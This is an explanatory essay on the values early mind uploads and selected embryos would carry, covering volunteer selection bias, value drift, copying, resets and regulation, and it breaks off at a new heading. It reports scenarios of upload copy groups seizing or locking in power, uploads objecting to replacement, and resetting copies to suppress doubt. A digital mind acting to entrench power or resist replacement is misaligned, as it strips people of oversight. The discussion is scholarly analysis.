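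Then they read a story set in 2050, in which a neuroscientist called Henry Willington injects himself with tiny machines that replace his brain cells one by one with simulated copies, until his body collapses and he wakes up inside a computer. Nine questions measured their approval, including whether he had acted morally and whether he deserved punishment. Approval correlated positively with Machiavellianism (0.18), psychopathy (0.15) and utilitarian judgments (0.26). It correlated negatively with sexual disgust (−0.32), so people who were more easily disgusted by sexual matters tended to approve less. Narcissism was not correlated with approval.

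Before collecting the data, the researchers registered a prediction that they would find a link with psychopathy. Their original statistical model showed a weak link, but it stopped being significant once they removed another connection that had not held up. A model with Machiavellianism in place of psychopathy fitted the data better. The body of the paper clearly labels this second analysis as exploratory, meaning that the researchers thought of it after seeing the data. The abstract, however, attributes the Machiavellianism result to "a pre-registered structural equation model", which makes it sound like a successful prediction.

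The underlying correlation of 0.18 is unlikely to be due to chance. With 1,007 people in the sample, the true figure for people like these is probably between about 0.12 and 0.24. It is less certain that Machiavellianism is the trait responsible, because people who score high on it also tend to score high on psychopathy (the two correlate at 0.53). In a model that included all three traits, only Machiavellianism had a significant effect, but that model fitted poorly.

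The result may also partly measure tolerance of rule-breaking, which would be higher among manipulative people too. In the story, Willington goes ahead without the permits required for human experimentation because they would take too long to obtain. Two of the nine questions were about whether the law should allow what he did and whether he should be punished. Someone who cares little about rules might approve of Willington without having any particular interest in uploading.

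### How far a weak correlation could shift a panel

Machiavellianism accounts for only about 3 percent of the variance in approval (0.18²), but selecting only the people who approve most would have a larger effect. If approval follows a normal distribution, average Machiavellianism rises linearly with approval, and the 1 percent of people who approve most volunteered, their approval would average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. Their Machiavellianism would average 0.48 standard deviations above the mean (0.18 × 2.67). The table gives the same calculation for other traits and for larger or smaller groups of volunteers.

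| Trait | Correlation with approval | Shift if the most approving 10 percent volunteer | Shift if 1 percent volunteer | Shift if one in a million volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.18 | +0.32 | +0.48 | +0.89 |
| Psychopathy | 0.15 | +0.26 | +0.40 | +0.74 |
| Utilitarian judgments | 0.26 | +0.46 | +0.69 | +1.29 |
| Narcissism | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Sexual disgust | −0.32 | −0.56 | −0.85 | −1.58 |

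The average of a random panel of five people would typically differ from the population average by about 0.45 standard deviations. The bias of 0.48 would therefore be larger than the typical random error in panels of about five or more people.

The average volunteer would still be fairly ordinary, more Machiavellian than about 68 percent of people, but the extremes matter more. About 2.3 percent of the population is at least two standard deviations above average in Machiavellianism, compared with about 6 percent of these volunteers. A panel of ten volunteers would have a 47 percent chance of including at least one such person, compared with 21 percent for ten people chosen at random. The other members of a committee can usually contain one ruthless person, but this would be harder if that person could make copies of himself.

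The shift in utilitarian judgments is larger and may matter more for the values passed on. A panel of volunteers would be more willing than most people to sacrifice someone for the sake of a larger number, which is the kind of decision powerful uploads might have to make. Laakasuo and his colleagues offer two explanations for why utilitarian people approve of uploading. They may see death as a terrible waste that uploading would prevent, or some of them may be manipulative people who use utilitarian arguments as cover. The two groups could give the same answers in a survey but behave very differently as uploads.

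All of these figures share a serious weakness, because people who approve of someone else's upload would not necessarily volunteer for their own. None of the nine questions asked participants whether they would undergo the procedure themselves, and only one, on how appealing they found the scientist's decision, comes close. Real volunteers might differ from other people more than the table suggests, since they would die in the procedure, or they might differ mainly in other ways, such as being terminally ill. The straight-line assumption is also untested where it matters most, because the most approving 1 percent of the 1,007 participants is only ten people. Users of a paid survey site are unusual too, and about 60 percent of these had a degree.

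There is also some evidence against the worry. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018) gave a personality questionnaire to 160 visitors to a public library in Espoo, Finland. One of the six traits it measured was Honesty-Humility, which is high in people who have little interest in status and luxury or in manipulating others for gain. None of the six predicted approval. However, a study of 160 people would detect a true correlation of 0.18 only about 63 percent of the time, so this result and the one behind the worry can both be right. At most, the evidence supports a modest tilt towards manipulative people among those who like the idea. Organisers should guard against that tilt without assuming that most volunteers would be manipulative.

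### Religion, disgust and science fiction

The Finnish library study was one of four in the 2018 paper, which had 952 participants in total. The others surveyed 268 Americans online, 221 more library visitors and 303 Finnish students. Everyone read a version of the same story. In the first library study, the researchers varied whether the scientist's mind ended up in a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain, which made no significant difference to approval. In the second, they varied whether his heart stopped along with his brain, which made no difference either.

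The participants' tastes and morals mattered more. In all four studies, people who enjoyed science fiction approved more, and people who gave more weight to purity and decency when judging right and wrong disapproved more. Religious people disapproved more in the United States, but in Finland religion made no difference once the researchers took moral attitudes into account. Older people tended to disapprove, so they may be the least willing to undergo a fatal scan even though they have the fewest years to lose.

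Attitudes to suicide might also matter, since uploading kills the body. Laakasuo and colleagues report that people who condemned suicide approved of uploading more. But they also say that higher scores on their suicide scale mean greater acceptance of suicide, which would reverse the finding. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they added moral attitudes to the analysis, so it should carry little weight either way.

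One of the library studies included a version of Schwartz's questionnaire on the ten types of value. Only tradition predicted disapproval of uploading, and that link disappeared after the researchers controlled for moral attitudes and interest in science fiction. Volunteers might therefore rank benevolence, power and security much as other people do, although a sample of 160 is too small to rule out small differences.

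The larger problem probably concerns sex and religion, the subjects on which countries differ most in the World Values Survey. Some sexual disgust items concern casual sex and pornography, so a panel 0.85 standard deviations below average on that scale would probably have unusually permissive views about both. Laakasuo said his group had found many times that sexual disgust predicts attitudes to uploading but could not explain why, according to PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*.

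*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, a 2023 paper by Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, examined how religious belief relates to approval of mind uploading. It used the same 1,007 people as the 2021 paper, so it is not independent confirmation, and its analysis was also exploratory. Participants chose among statements about what happens after death. On a scale from 1 to 7, average approval was 4.58 among the 298 who believed that the mind ends at death, 4.21 among the 369 who were unsure, and 3.91 among the 340 who believed that it survives. People who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things also approved less, whatever they believed about the afterlife.

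A gap of two-thirds of a point is not large, and many believers evidently had no objection. But the groups would differ more, proportionally, among the people keenest on uploading. Judging by the paper's margins of error, individual scores typically lay about 1.45 points from their group's average. If scores followed a normal distribution, about 9 percent of the people who expected nothing after death would score above 6.5, compared with about 4 percent of believers. The sample was also much less religious than the world's population, roughly three-quarters of which identifies with a religion. About a third of the sample was atheist and almost another third agnostic.

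Active disapproval of uploading among people who expect an afterlife suggests that many of them regard it as a kind of suicide, or as taking a decision that belongs to God. If they only thought it unnecessary, they might be expected to ignore it, just as people who do not need glasses do not condemn those who wear them. Religious communities might therefore try to ban uploading or expel members who took part, which would discourage even believers who privately had no objection.

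### Cryonics members and the reference genome

Cryonics is the nearest existing parallel to volunteering for an upload. Cryonics organisations store people's bodies, or only their heads, at very low temperatures after legal death, in the hope that future technology can revive them. Some members expect to be revived as uploads. James Bedford became the first person preserved this way in 1967, and since then organisations have preserved only a few hundred people, while a few thousand more have signed up. Alcor, a leading provider, charges about $220,000 for a whole body and $80,000 for a head. Roughly three-quarters of its members are men.

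These fees are a smaller obstacle than they seem, because most members pay through life insurance, which costs a healthy young person relatively little. A large part of the middle class in rich countries could join but does not want to. A few thousand members amount to fewer than one person in a million, which is the extreme case in the table above. Many people presumably stay away because nobody has shown that cryonics works, and a successful upload would attract far more interest. But the first volunteers would have to agree before any upload had succeeded.

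The human reference genome, the standard sequence with which geneticists compare other people's DNA, became narrow by a different process. The Human Genome Project recruited donors anonymously, partly through a newspaper advertisement in Buffalo, New York. About 70 percent of the finished reference came from one man, known as RP11. The sequencing centres kept using his sample because the laboratory had prepared an especially good set of fragments from it. He was not a founder or a paying customer, and nobody thought his DNA was better than anyone else's.

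Brain emulation could go the same way. A team that had spent years getting one person's model to run stably would find it easier to keep improving that model than to start again with another brain. Geneticists took about two decades to address the same problem. In 2023 the Human Pangenome Reference Consortium published a draft built from the genomes of 47 people of varied ancestry. Changing the standard could be harder with uploads because, unlike a reference genome, an upload might object to being replaced.

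### Choosing uploads by lottery

A government that wanted a representative panel could choose its members by lottery, as many already do for citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people study a policy question and make recommendations. Organisers send invitations at random, then pick members from those who accept, using quotas for characteristics such as age, sex, region and education.

*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (2021), by Bailey Flanigan, Paul Gölz and colleagues, describes a fairer way to do this last step. Typically only 2 to 5 percent of the people invited agree to take part. Older methods filled the seats one at a time, drawing each member from whichever group was furthest short of its quota, and this left some volunteers with almost no chance of selection. The newer method uses a lottery to choose among whole panels that meet all the quotas, with the odds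 set so that the volunteer with the lowest chance has as high a chance as possible. By 2021, organisers had used it for more than forty assemblies.

This method treats volunteers fairly, but it cannot bring in the views of people who decline. Assembly members usually give up a few weekends and have their expenses paid, whereas people who agreed to be scanned would give up their lives. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, sent about 30,000 invitations and received about 1,700 acceptances for 110 places, or roughly fifteen volunteers for each place. If one person in ten thousand agreed to be scanned, a panel of a hundred uploads would require about fifteen million invitations to have the same choice of candidates.

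The invitations would be affordable, but selection bias would be harder to deal with, and it would probably grow as take-up fell. If willingness to volunteer correlated with Machiavellianism as strongly as approval of uploading does, a take-up of 2 to 5 percent would shift the volunteers' average Machiavellianism by about 0.4 standard deviations, and a take-up of one in ten thousand would shift it by 0.7.

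Organisers could remove part of this bias by setting quotas for attitudes as well as for age and sex. Climate Assembly UK, for example, chose members whose levels of concern about climate change matched the population's. The organisers of an upload lottery could give every volunteer Schwartz's questionnaire and a test of Machiavellianism, then choose a panel whose average scores matched the population's. The shortened Machiavellianism scale in the 2021 study had a reliability of 0.83, meaning that about 83 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. If everyone answered honestly, matching on such a test would cut a bias of 0.48 standard deviations to about 0.08 (0.48 × 0.17).

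Screening volunteers with a personality questionnaire would be a great improvement, but a manipulative person who wanted to be uploaded would not admit that he likes to manipulate people. Organisers could also interview former colleagues, check criminal records and look for a history of keeping promises even when it was against the volunteer's interests. These checks would catch some people, but they would also favour volunteers with long, well-documented careers. Neither checks nor quotas could bring in people whose religion forbids a scan.

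Changing the procedure might improve representativeness more than better statistics would. If scanning were harmless, or if organisers scanned only people who had died naturally and had consented beforehand, many more people might agree. Before England adopted presumed consent for organ donation in 2020, roughly two in five people in the UK had joined the organ donor register. If a similar share agreed to scanning, the shift in Machiavellianism would be only about 0.17 standard deviations. Scanning after natural death would also distort the sample, because most people in rich countries die old and many have dementia, while a sudden death elsewhere would usually leave too little time to preserve the brain. A harmless scanner would avoid these problems, but nobody knows how to build one that records every synapse in a living human brain.

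Someone would also need the power to impose a lottery. A company that had spent billions on its first scan would want a candidate with the skills it needed, and a dying founder would be unlikely to give up his place to a stranger. A government could make random selection a condition of funding or of a licence, much as it sets rules for clinical trials. It would need to set this condition before any laboratory had a working scanner and a volunteer, or the condition would come too late to affect the first uploads.

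## What happens to an uploaded person's values afterwards

A government that chose the first uploads by lottery would decide only whose values they started with. The snapshot, the file the scan produces, cannot change, but a running upload would have to be able to change through experience to be a good copy of a person. It would form memories, make friends and lose arguments, and some of these experiences would alter what it cared about.

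The Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), a report from a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, presents emulation as a possible way to make software that is aligned with humans because it is based directly on human brains. If the scan is accurate, the upload should be aligned in this way for its first hour. Its values a year later would depend on what its operators did with it, such as leaving it running, resetting it to the original scan at intervals, or letting it edit itself.

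### An upload left running

In their work on lock-in, Finnveden and colleagues list four things that change people's values: physical conditions such as hunger, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. Operators could leave hunger and the decay of brain tissue out of the simulation. But ageing is partly the accumulation of experience, which would continue. Hanson expects uploads to lose mental flexibility as they gain experience, even on perfect hardware.

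Social pressure might affect an upload more than it affected the original person, because an upload would probably keep different company. According to *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020), digital minds with humanlike abilities could likely run at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. Suppose an upload runs a thousand times faster than the original person. A one-minute phone call to her daughter would last almost seventeen hours for her, most of it spent waiting for the next word. She would soon find it easier to talk to other uploads, many of whom might be copies of herself.

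An uploaded woman whose mind ran a thousand times faster than a biological brain would live another 83 years in one calendar month. A board that reviewed her values once a year would meet someone with a thousand years more experience than the woman it had approved. The longest human life on record is 122 years, so nobody has evidence about how a thousand years of experience would affect a person's priorities.

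The original person might have welcomed some of the changes, and uploading would make this easier to find out. Nobody can ask an eighteenth-century slave trader what he thinks of modern views on his trade, but operators could run an upload's earlier snapshot, show it how its successor now thinks and let the two argue. The snapshot's answer would still depend on how it was briefed. If it heard only its successor's side, it might approve of almost anything, and if it heard a frightening summary, it might reject a change it would have accepted after a week's thought.

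### An upload returned to its snapshot

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a commercial reason to reset uploads. How well people work varies greatly with how tired, distracted or bored they are. An employer could save an upload's state regularly, find the state in which it worked best, and start a copy from that state for each short task, then delete the copy and use the hardware for a fresh one. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

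Resetting would also limit changes in the upload's values, but it would not prevent them entirely. For longer jobs, Shulman suggests saving a new state after the upload has learned the necessary material. Suppose a lawyer is scanned in January and spends two months learning the tax code. If her employer saves her again in March and discards the January file, every later reset returns her to her March state. After ten updates, she could have changed a good deal, though no single working copy would have lived long enough to notice.

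A copy's values also depend on when the upload's state was saved, because most people are more generous on some days than on others. An operator who wanted a harsh prison guard could search an upload's saved states for one from the evening after she was robbed. Copies of that state would accurately reflect how she was for a few hours but misrepresent how she was for the rest of her life.

A reset upload would also need someone to tell it what had happened since the scan. A person scanned in 2060 and restarted in 2100 would use their 2060 values to judge facts that someone else had selected. The upload could change its mind during the working day, but it would lose the new opinion at the next reset. It would therefore have high fidelity but almost no openness to revision.

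### An upload that edits itself

Uploads could also alter the software that runs them. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that a true upload could raise its own intelligence this way and might then prevent an AI catastrophe. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Anna Salamon, presenting joint work with Shulman, was more cautious about how long an upload would remain recognisably human. She called emulation "not a stable resting point", though she said it may help people to build safe AI.

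Editing could change an uploaded person's values. In *Embracing competitive developments*, Koene (2011) expects some minds to learn to modify their own reward mechanisms, the processes that make some outcomes feel worth pursuing, to obtain more reward over time. Koene, a neuroscientist who advocates uploading, thinks humans have already begun to do this. He also warns that a mind without a fixed purpose based on inborn drives can become nihilistic. An upload who found bookkeeping dull might adjust herself to enjoy it, which seems harmless. But if she did the same for every activity she disliked, she would eventually have little reason to prefer one to another.

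In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative proposals, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) see benefits in mental editing, such as breaking an addiction or making a promise that one will certainly keep. They also worry about people who fail to foresee the drawbacks of a change that then makes them unwilling to reverse it. For example, a widow might turn down her capacity for grief to meet a deadline. She would then miss her husband less, and so see no reason to turn it back up.

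As one safeguard, they suggest letting an earlier saved state watch the effects of an edit and then approve or veto it. The widow's state from before the edit would probably notice what she had lost. This leaves open which earlier state should have the veto. If each version needs only the approval of the one before, a long series of small edits could end far from the original, just as a family's priorities could change greatly over ten generations even if every parent approved of their children. If the original snapshot always holds the veto, the upload can never adopt a value that the person was not ready for on the day of the scan. Giving the veto to a state from several edits back would slow the drift but not stop it.

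### Errors in the copy

Some changes to an upload's values might happen before it first woke up. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen rates the risk of altered values as much higher for brain emulation than for the other methods he compares, which include gene editing and implants that connect two brains. He says repeatedly that the comparative figures in his summary table are made up, so the ranking depends entirely on his argument for it.

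He argues that the structures beneath the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, carry much of a person's motivation and are harder to model. They include the hypothalamus, which helps to control hunger, sex and parental care, and the groups of midbrain cells that release dopamine. He says their physiology varies more than the cortex's, so researchers would need to do considerably more work on them. Kimberly Siletti and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than three million cell nuclei from across the adult human brain and found especially high diversity among the neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain, which gives his claim some support.

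His second concern is how engineers would fill the gaps. They would copy as much as they could and settle the remaining details by seeing what worked, whereas in ordinary people upbringing settles many of those details. Suppose two settings for some poorly understood group of cells both produce an upload that speaks fluently, remembers its past and does good physics, but one setting leaves it feeling little when its children are unhappy. Engineers who test only speech, memory and physics would have no reason to prefer either setting.

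Some drugs for Parkinson's disease provide a milder example of motivation changing while the rest of the mind stays much the same. These drugs, called dopamine agonists, imitate dopamine in the brain. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) studied 3,090 patients and found problems such as compulsive gambling, shopping or binge eating in 17 percent of those taking dopamine agonists, compared with 7 percent of the others. The study was observational, so the drugs may not explain the whole difference, but the symptoms often fade when doctors reduce the dose.

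Testers could give a person a values questionnaire before the scan and compare the upload's answers, but both scores would contain measurement error. If the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.83, like the Machiavellianism scale that Laakasuo's group used, the typical error in one score would be √(1 − 0.83), or 0.41 standard deviations. The difference between two scores would have a typical error of 0.41 × √2, or 0.58, so a single comparison could easily miss a real shift of half a standard deviation.

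Testing the upload repeatedly with differently worded questions would reduce the error in its answers, but not in the volunteer's. The volunteer would also need to answer many versions of the questions before the scan, because they couldn't be questioned after a fatal one. Relatives might be better judges than any questionnaire, at least of whether the upload still cared about them.

### Groups of copies

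Every copy of an upload would inherit its errors along with its virtues. Following Hanson, Shulman expects owners to keep making copies as long as a copy's wages exceed the cost of its hardware. As the number of workers grew, wages would fall and the price of computing would rise until a copy's wages only just covered its hardware. A lineage of copies with even a modest productivity advantage could then outbid the others for hardware. Most of a workforce could come to share one person's values, even if no employer cared about them.

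Shulman adds that the copies might act as a single body. He calls a group of related uploads a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. A member would let its employer delete it after an hour's work and replace it with a fresh copy. Most people today would find this horrifying, but the first uploads would not be typical people.

He gives several reasons why some volunteers would accept deletion. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection with a later person, such as shared memories and intentions, and someone who agrees might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. In a 2009 survey, philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives,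 and slightly fewer the view that the person dies. A volunteer could also believe that deletion is death and accept it for a cause, as some soldiers do.

Even a selfish upload might want its copies to care about one another. If A is about to become B and C and cares equally about both, A will do best if B and C each care about the other as much as about themselves. An upload could therefore train or edit this attitude into its successors before copying itself.

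A group of this kind could do things that ordinary organisations find difficult. Its owners could test thousands of copies with staged temptations and keep using a saved state that had passed. Copies could agree to be deleted after a limited time, before different experiences made their values diverge. The group could keep a trade secret without relying on the courts, because no member would want to sell it.

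Shulman's most alarming example is a war in which the side that strikes first destroys its enemy but loses 90 percent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. For ordinary people, striking first would mean a 90 percent chance of death. A superorganism could replace its lost members on new hardware, so it would have much less reason to hold back.

Copies with the same values may still fail to cooperate, because people want many things for themselves. Finnveden and colleagues point out that copies of one human brain could come into conflict, with each pursuing its own happiness. If a father with one daughter were uploaded and copied a thousand times, every copy would want to spend time with her. The copies would cooperate easily on goals that any of them could achieve for all, such as curing a disease or winning an election. Shulman's argument therefore applies best to people who care much more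 about a cause than about their own lives, and employers or governments would have reasons to look for such people.

### Selection among copies

Suppose ten people become the first uploads and employers make a million copies of them. Four of the ten accept deletion after each task, which makes them cheaper to use, and the three most productive of the ten are among these four.

| Original | Accepts deletion | Copies | Share of the workforce |
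|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | 500,000 | 50% |
| Ben | Yes | 250,000 | 25% |
| Chloe | Yes | 100,000 | 10% |
| David | No | 50,000 | 5% |
| Elif | Yes | 40,000 | 4% |
| Farid | No | 25,000 | 2.5% |
| Grace | No | 15,000 | 1.5% |
| Hiro | No | 10,000 | 1% |
| Inês | No | 7,000 | 0.7% |
| Jakub | No | 3,000 | 0.3% |

Forty percent of the originals accept deletion, compared with 89 percent of the workforce. If every copy could vote, Anna's and Ben's copies would outvote the other eight lineages combined by 750,000 to 250,000.

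The workforce would also be much less varied than ten people. If the originals were a random sample, the typical error of the workforce's average opinion, compared with humanity's, would be

√(p₁² + p₂² + … + p₁₀²)

standard deviations, where each p is one original's share of the copies. With equal shares the error would be 0.32. With the shares in the table it is 0.57, about the same as for a random panel of three people.

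A smaller gap in demand could also produce an imbalance. If the ten lineages started with equal numbers and one grew 10 percent faster each month than the rest, it would make up 52 percent of the workforce after two years and 92 percent after four.

Selection could also change values from one generation of copies to the next. Shulman imagines an employer who trains thousands or millions of copies of one upload in different ways, uses the best performers as the template for the next round and deletes the rest. The employer could also try software changes that mimic drugs or brain surgery, most of which would make the copies ill or stupid, though a few might help.

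The formula for the effect of choosing employees, shift = r × i, also applies to choosing among copies. The best of a thousand copies would typically perform about 3.2 standard deviations above the average copy. If willingness to object to instructions has a correlation of −0.1 with performance, and copies of one person vary a tenth as much in this trait as different people do, each round of selection would lower it by only about 0.03 of the ordinary human standard deviation. An employer who looked at one round at a time would see almost no change. Yet thirty weekly rounds would lower it by about a whole standard deviation in seven months, provided that each round of training produced fresh variation. These assumptions are only illustrative.

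Employers would mainly select for willingness to work long hours, accept deletion and follow instructions. Koene thinks that if competition is all-pervasive, a successful mind needs above all a reward mechanism directed at survival. This seems to conflict with Shulman's prediction that the winners would be ready to die, but the two views are compatible if the lineage is what survives, as when worker bees die for their hive.

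Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes scenarios in which unguided evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation while gradually eliminating the forms of life that people value. Shulman lists happiness, conscious experience and humour among the possible losses. Competition could force an alteration that raised productivity into widespread use, even if it carried some risk of insanity or changed values. Shulman concludes that people might do best to select, test and cultivate the early uploads for benevolence, since these uploads could later form the groups that end the competition.

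### How saved states could hold values fixed

Competition among copies would keep changing their values, but a group strong enough to stop the competition could also stop the change. Shulman describes a government that fills its army, police and civil service with copies made from a saved version of one upload, and replaces each copy after a short period of work, before it has time to develop doubts. It could assign a copy to watch each of its other residents. He thinks such a government could use this power to ban weapons of mass destruction or protect a democratic constitution, and equally to create a permanent totalitarian regime.

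Finnveden and colleagues describe how an institution could keep its values unchanged for much longer. It would store copies of one or more minds that held those values in many places. Computers would regularly compare the copies and correct any that differed from the majority. If each copy had an independent 1 percent chance of damage at a given point in the file, the majority would be wrong there about 0.03 percent of the time with three copies and about 0.001 percent of the time with five.

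The institution would still have to apply its old values to new situations. When a hard case arose, it would start several copies of the stored mind, describe the case to each in a different order, and let them compare their conclusions. It would then shut them down before they could absorb anything else. It would frequently reset workers on routine jobs to a state it had tested. A researcher might need years of learning, so copies who knew less would supervise her and approve each result.

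Some of the tests would be far more thorough than any an employer can give a human being. The institution could hold thousands of conversations with copies of the same person, some of them stressed or drugged, and could place a copy in a simulated environment for years to see what became of it. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that resetting and testing human minds in this way would raise severe ethical problems. They discuss it partly because unscrupulous people might do it anyway.

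Voting among copies is a weaker safeguard than storing duplicate files. If eleven judges each have an independent 5 percent chance of drifting, a majority will drift only about six times in a million. But eleven copies of one person are likely to be convinced by the same bad argument and drift together. Finnveden and colleagues propose the majority vote only for drift that is effectively random. For other drift, they suggest that less-informed copies should judge the better-informed ones, and that a sufficiently cautious institution could keep its minds away from troublesome arguments. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy altogether.

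They regard the storage part of the argument as solid. They are somewhat less certain about preventing drift, but think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They are describing what would be feasible for an institution that already dominated the world, not forecasting what will happen. They also prefer newly designed AI to uploads for most of these jobs, because people have selfish aims and drift unnecessarily, though they suggest operators might modify uploads to reduce both faults. Even an institution run by other kinds of AI might keep an upload of its founder to consult on hard cases.

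AI developers can pause a system, copy it, run the copies through different tests and go back to an earlier version if something goes wrong. The same techniques would work on uploads, which is a real advantage over trying to improve the character of ordinary human beings. But they would work regardless of whose values they preserved. If an upload became cruel, a conscientious board could restore an earlier version, but a dictator could also use this method to reset an uploaded police officer who had begun to pity his prisoners.

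Finnveden and colleagues report conflicting evidence on how much a dictator would gain from not ageing. Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but Anders Sandberg estimates that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer. If Sandberg is right, uploading a dictator would do little by itself to extend their rule, because most dictators lose power for reasons other than ageing. Copying a loyal officer would matter more, since coups need the help, or at least the inaction, of soldiers and police.

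Hanson's reply to Shulman, the blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, treats the paper as support for the belief that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. A group of copies might fall well short of ruling the world as a single mind would. Copies with identical aims still have different information, and large organisations make serious mistakes even when everyone in them means well. But a group would not have to run the world perfectly to prevent anyone else from changing its values.

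### Rules on copying and votes

Shulman and Bostrom consider how to regulate copying by imagining that humans could reproduce as fast as software. If anyone could use a machine to turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, they argue, societies would soon limit the practice to keep their welfare systems from going bankrupt. A government might require parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or issue a limited number of permits. Similar rules could apply to uploads.

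For elections, they suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. Under this rule, Anna's 500,000 copies would have one vote between them, and so would Jakub's 3,000. The ballot that Anna's and Ben's copies won by three to one would go eight to two against them. People would then have no reason to make copies to win elections. In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, societies must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds.

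Sharing one vote among copies becomes less fair as the copies grow apart. A copy who leaves her job, works among different people for fifty years and comes to disagree with Anna about nearly everything is hardly the same voter, but she would still have one 500,000th of a vote. Giving her a full vote after some period of independence would be fairer, but an organisation willing to wait could then create copies years ahead to gain votes. A government could reduce this problem by limiting how many copies gain full votes each year.

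The rule also depends on people copying themselves. If a company owned Anna's saved state and made the copies, the company would have no vote to share with them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that copies made illegally might face limits on their political power, to reduce the incentive to make them. That could work, but it would penalise the copies for something their makers did.

Sharing votes would not reduce economic influence, since Anna's copies would still hold half the jobs. A cap on copies would limit that influence more directly, but a high cap might not be enough. If no original could have more than 100,000 copies and employers did not replace the missing workers, the workforce in the table would shrink to 450,000. Its average opinion would be about as accurate as that of six random people, up from three. But 76 percent of the workforce would still come from the four originals who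 accept deletion.

Requiring uploads' consent would not solve this problem. Bostrom and Shulman hold that no mind capable of informed consent should be made to work without giving it. They also recognise that consent would be a weak protection if one unusually compliant person could copy himself into an enormous exploited underclass. Every copy might sincerely agree, and a society that relied on consent alone would come to consist mostly of copies of the people most inclined to give it.

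*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticises the whole list as too conservative and too anthropomorphic, like an attempt to adapt the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world where its basic concepts no longer apply. The difficulty of counting Anna's copies as either one voter or half a million supports this objection. But early uploads would be much more like ordinary people than most other digital minds would be, so rules adapted from human law seem a sensible place to start.

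Other proposals would make it harder for one lineage to control the use of force. Bostrom and Shulman want several parts of society to jointly supervise any autonomous army or police force, with active measures against coups. A government could limit each lineage to a small share of posts in the police, the army and the courts. Bostrom and Shulman also advise against making many specific permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the will to reverse them.

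None of these rules would work if people could make copies in secret, so Bostrom and Shulman argue that society would have to be able to monitor any computer capable of running such minds, including private ones. To protect privacy, they suggest that a digital inspector could examine a machine, report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memory of everything else. A company being inspected would reasonably want to know who had chosen the inspector's saved state. All parties could read the inspector's code, but reading an upload's code would not easily reveal its loyalties, so an upload would be a poor inspector unless rival groups had tested it together.

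Countries would also have to agree on the rules. Shulman warns that if uploads made economies double every few weeks, a country that allowed self-sacrificing copies could soon overpower those that restricted them. A country that capped copying might therefore have only a few months to persuade the others to do the same.

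## Who would choose embryos, and how much they could choose

Embryo selection could involve far more people than uploading, because the parents survive it and the resulting child, unlike an upload, can't be copied. Its supporters expect enhanced children to grow up in many families and countries, and so to hold a wide range of values. For now, few families use it, most of them well off, and selecting embryos by genetic score has only a small effect on a child's traits. Stronger methods could have a much larger effect, but they could also shift the choice from parents to laboratory owners.

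### Who uses embryo selection and who pays

IVF accounted for about 2.6 percent of American births in 2023, or roughly 96,000 babies. Only some of these families bought polygenic scores. Clinics do not offer the scores as standard care, according to the review *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*. Customers buy them from a handful of companies. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* lists Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus.

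Nucleus launched its embryo service at $5,999, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*. In a press release, Nucleus puts the price of an IVF cycle at up to $25,000 and claims that most women need three to six cycles to have a baby. A fertile couple who used IVF only to have their embryos scored would pay up to $31,000 for one cycle and the service, more than a third of what a typical American household earns in a year. Six cycles and the service would cost up to $156,000.

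Couples who already need IVF pay extra only for scoring the embryos, so many of the first enhanced children will have parents who are older than average and had trouble conceiving. Benson-Tilsen suggests in *Downside risks of genomic selection* that people prepared to spend this much on a child are probably unusually caring and competent. If so, they would still be an unusual group. D'Agostino (2026) observes in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford.

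Public funding changes who can choose embryos. Israel's health insurance pays for IVF for women up to age 45 until they have two children, and IVF accounts for about one in twenty births there, roughly twice the American share. *The new frontier in assisted reproduction* contrasts Israel's enthusiasm for reproductive technology with Germany's legal caution and the free market in the United States. But a government that pays for IVF need not pay to have embryos scored for intelligence, and it may forbid the scoring. Singapore does not permit polygenic screening of embryos, according to *Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement*. Subsidies could therefore bring in poorer parents while giving them fewer traits to choose from than rich Americans have.

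Ancestry limits how much parents can gain from choosing embryos, whatever they can pay. Researchers have built most scores from the DNA of people of European descent, and the scores predict less well for everyone else. Emily Merchant, a scholar quoted by UC Davis, says the latest score for years of education explains about 15 percent of the differences among unrelated white Americans and almost none among people of colour. Newer scores may do better. The developers of one intelligence score found that it kept about two-thirds of its predictive strength among African Americans. A Nigerian couple would still gain less than a Danish couple who paid the same price.

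### How many parents would want it

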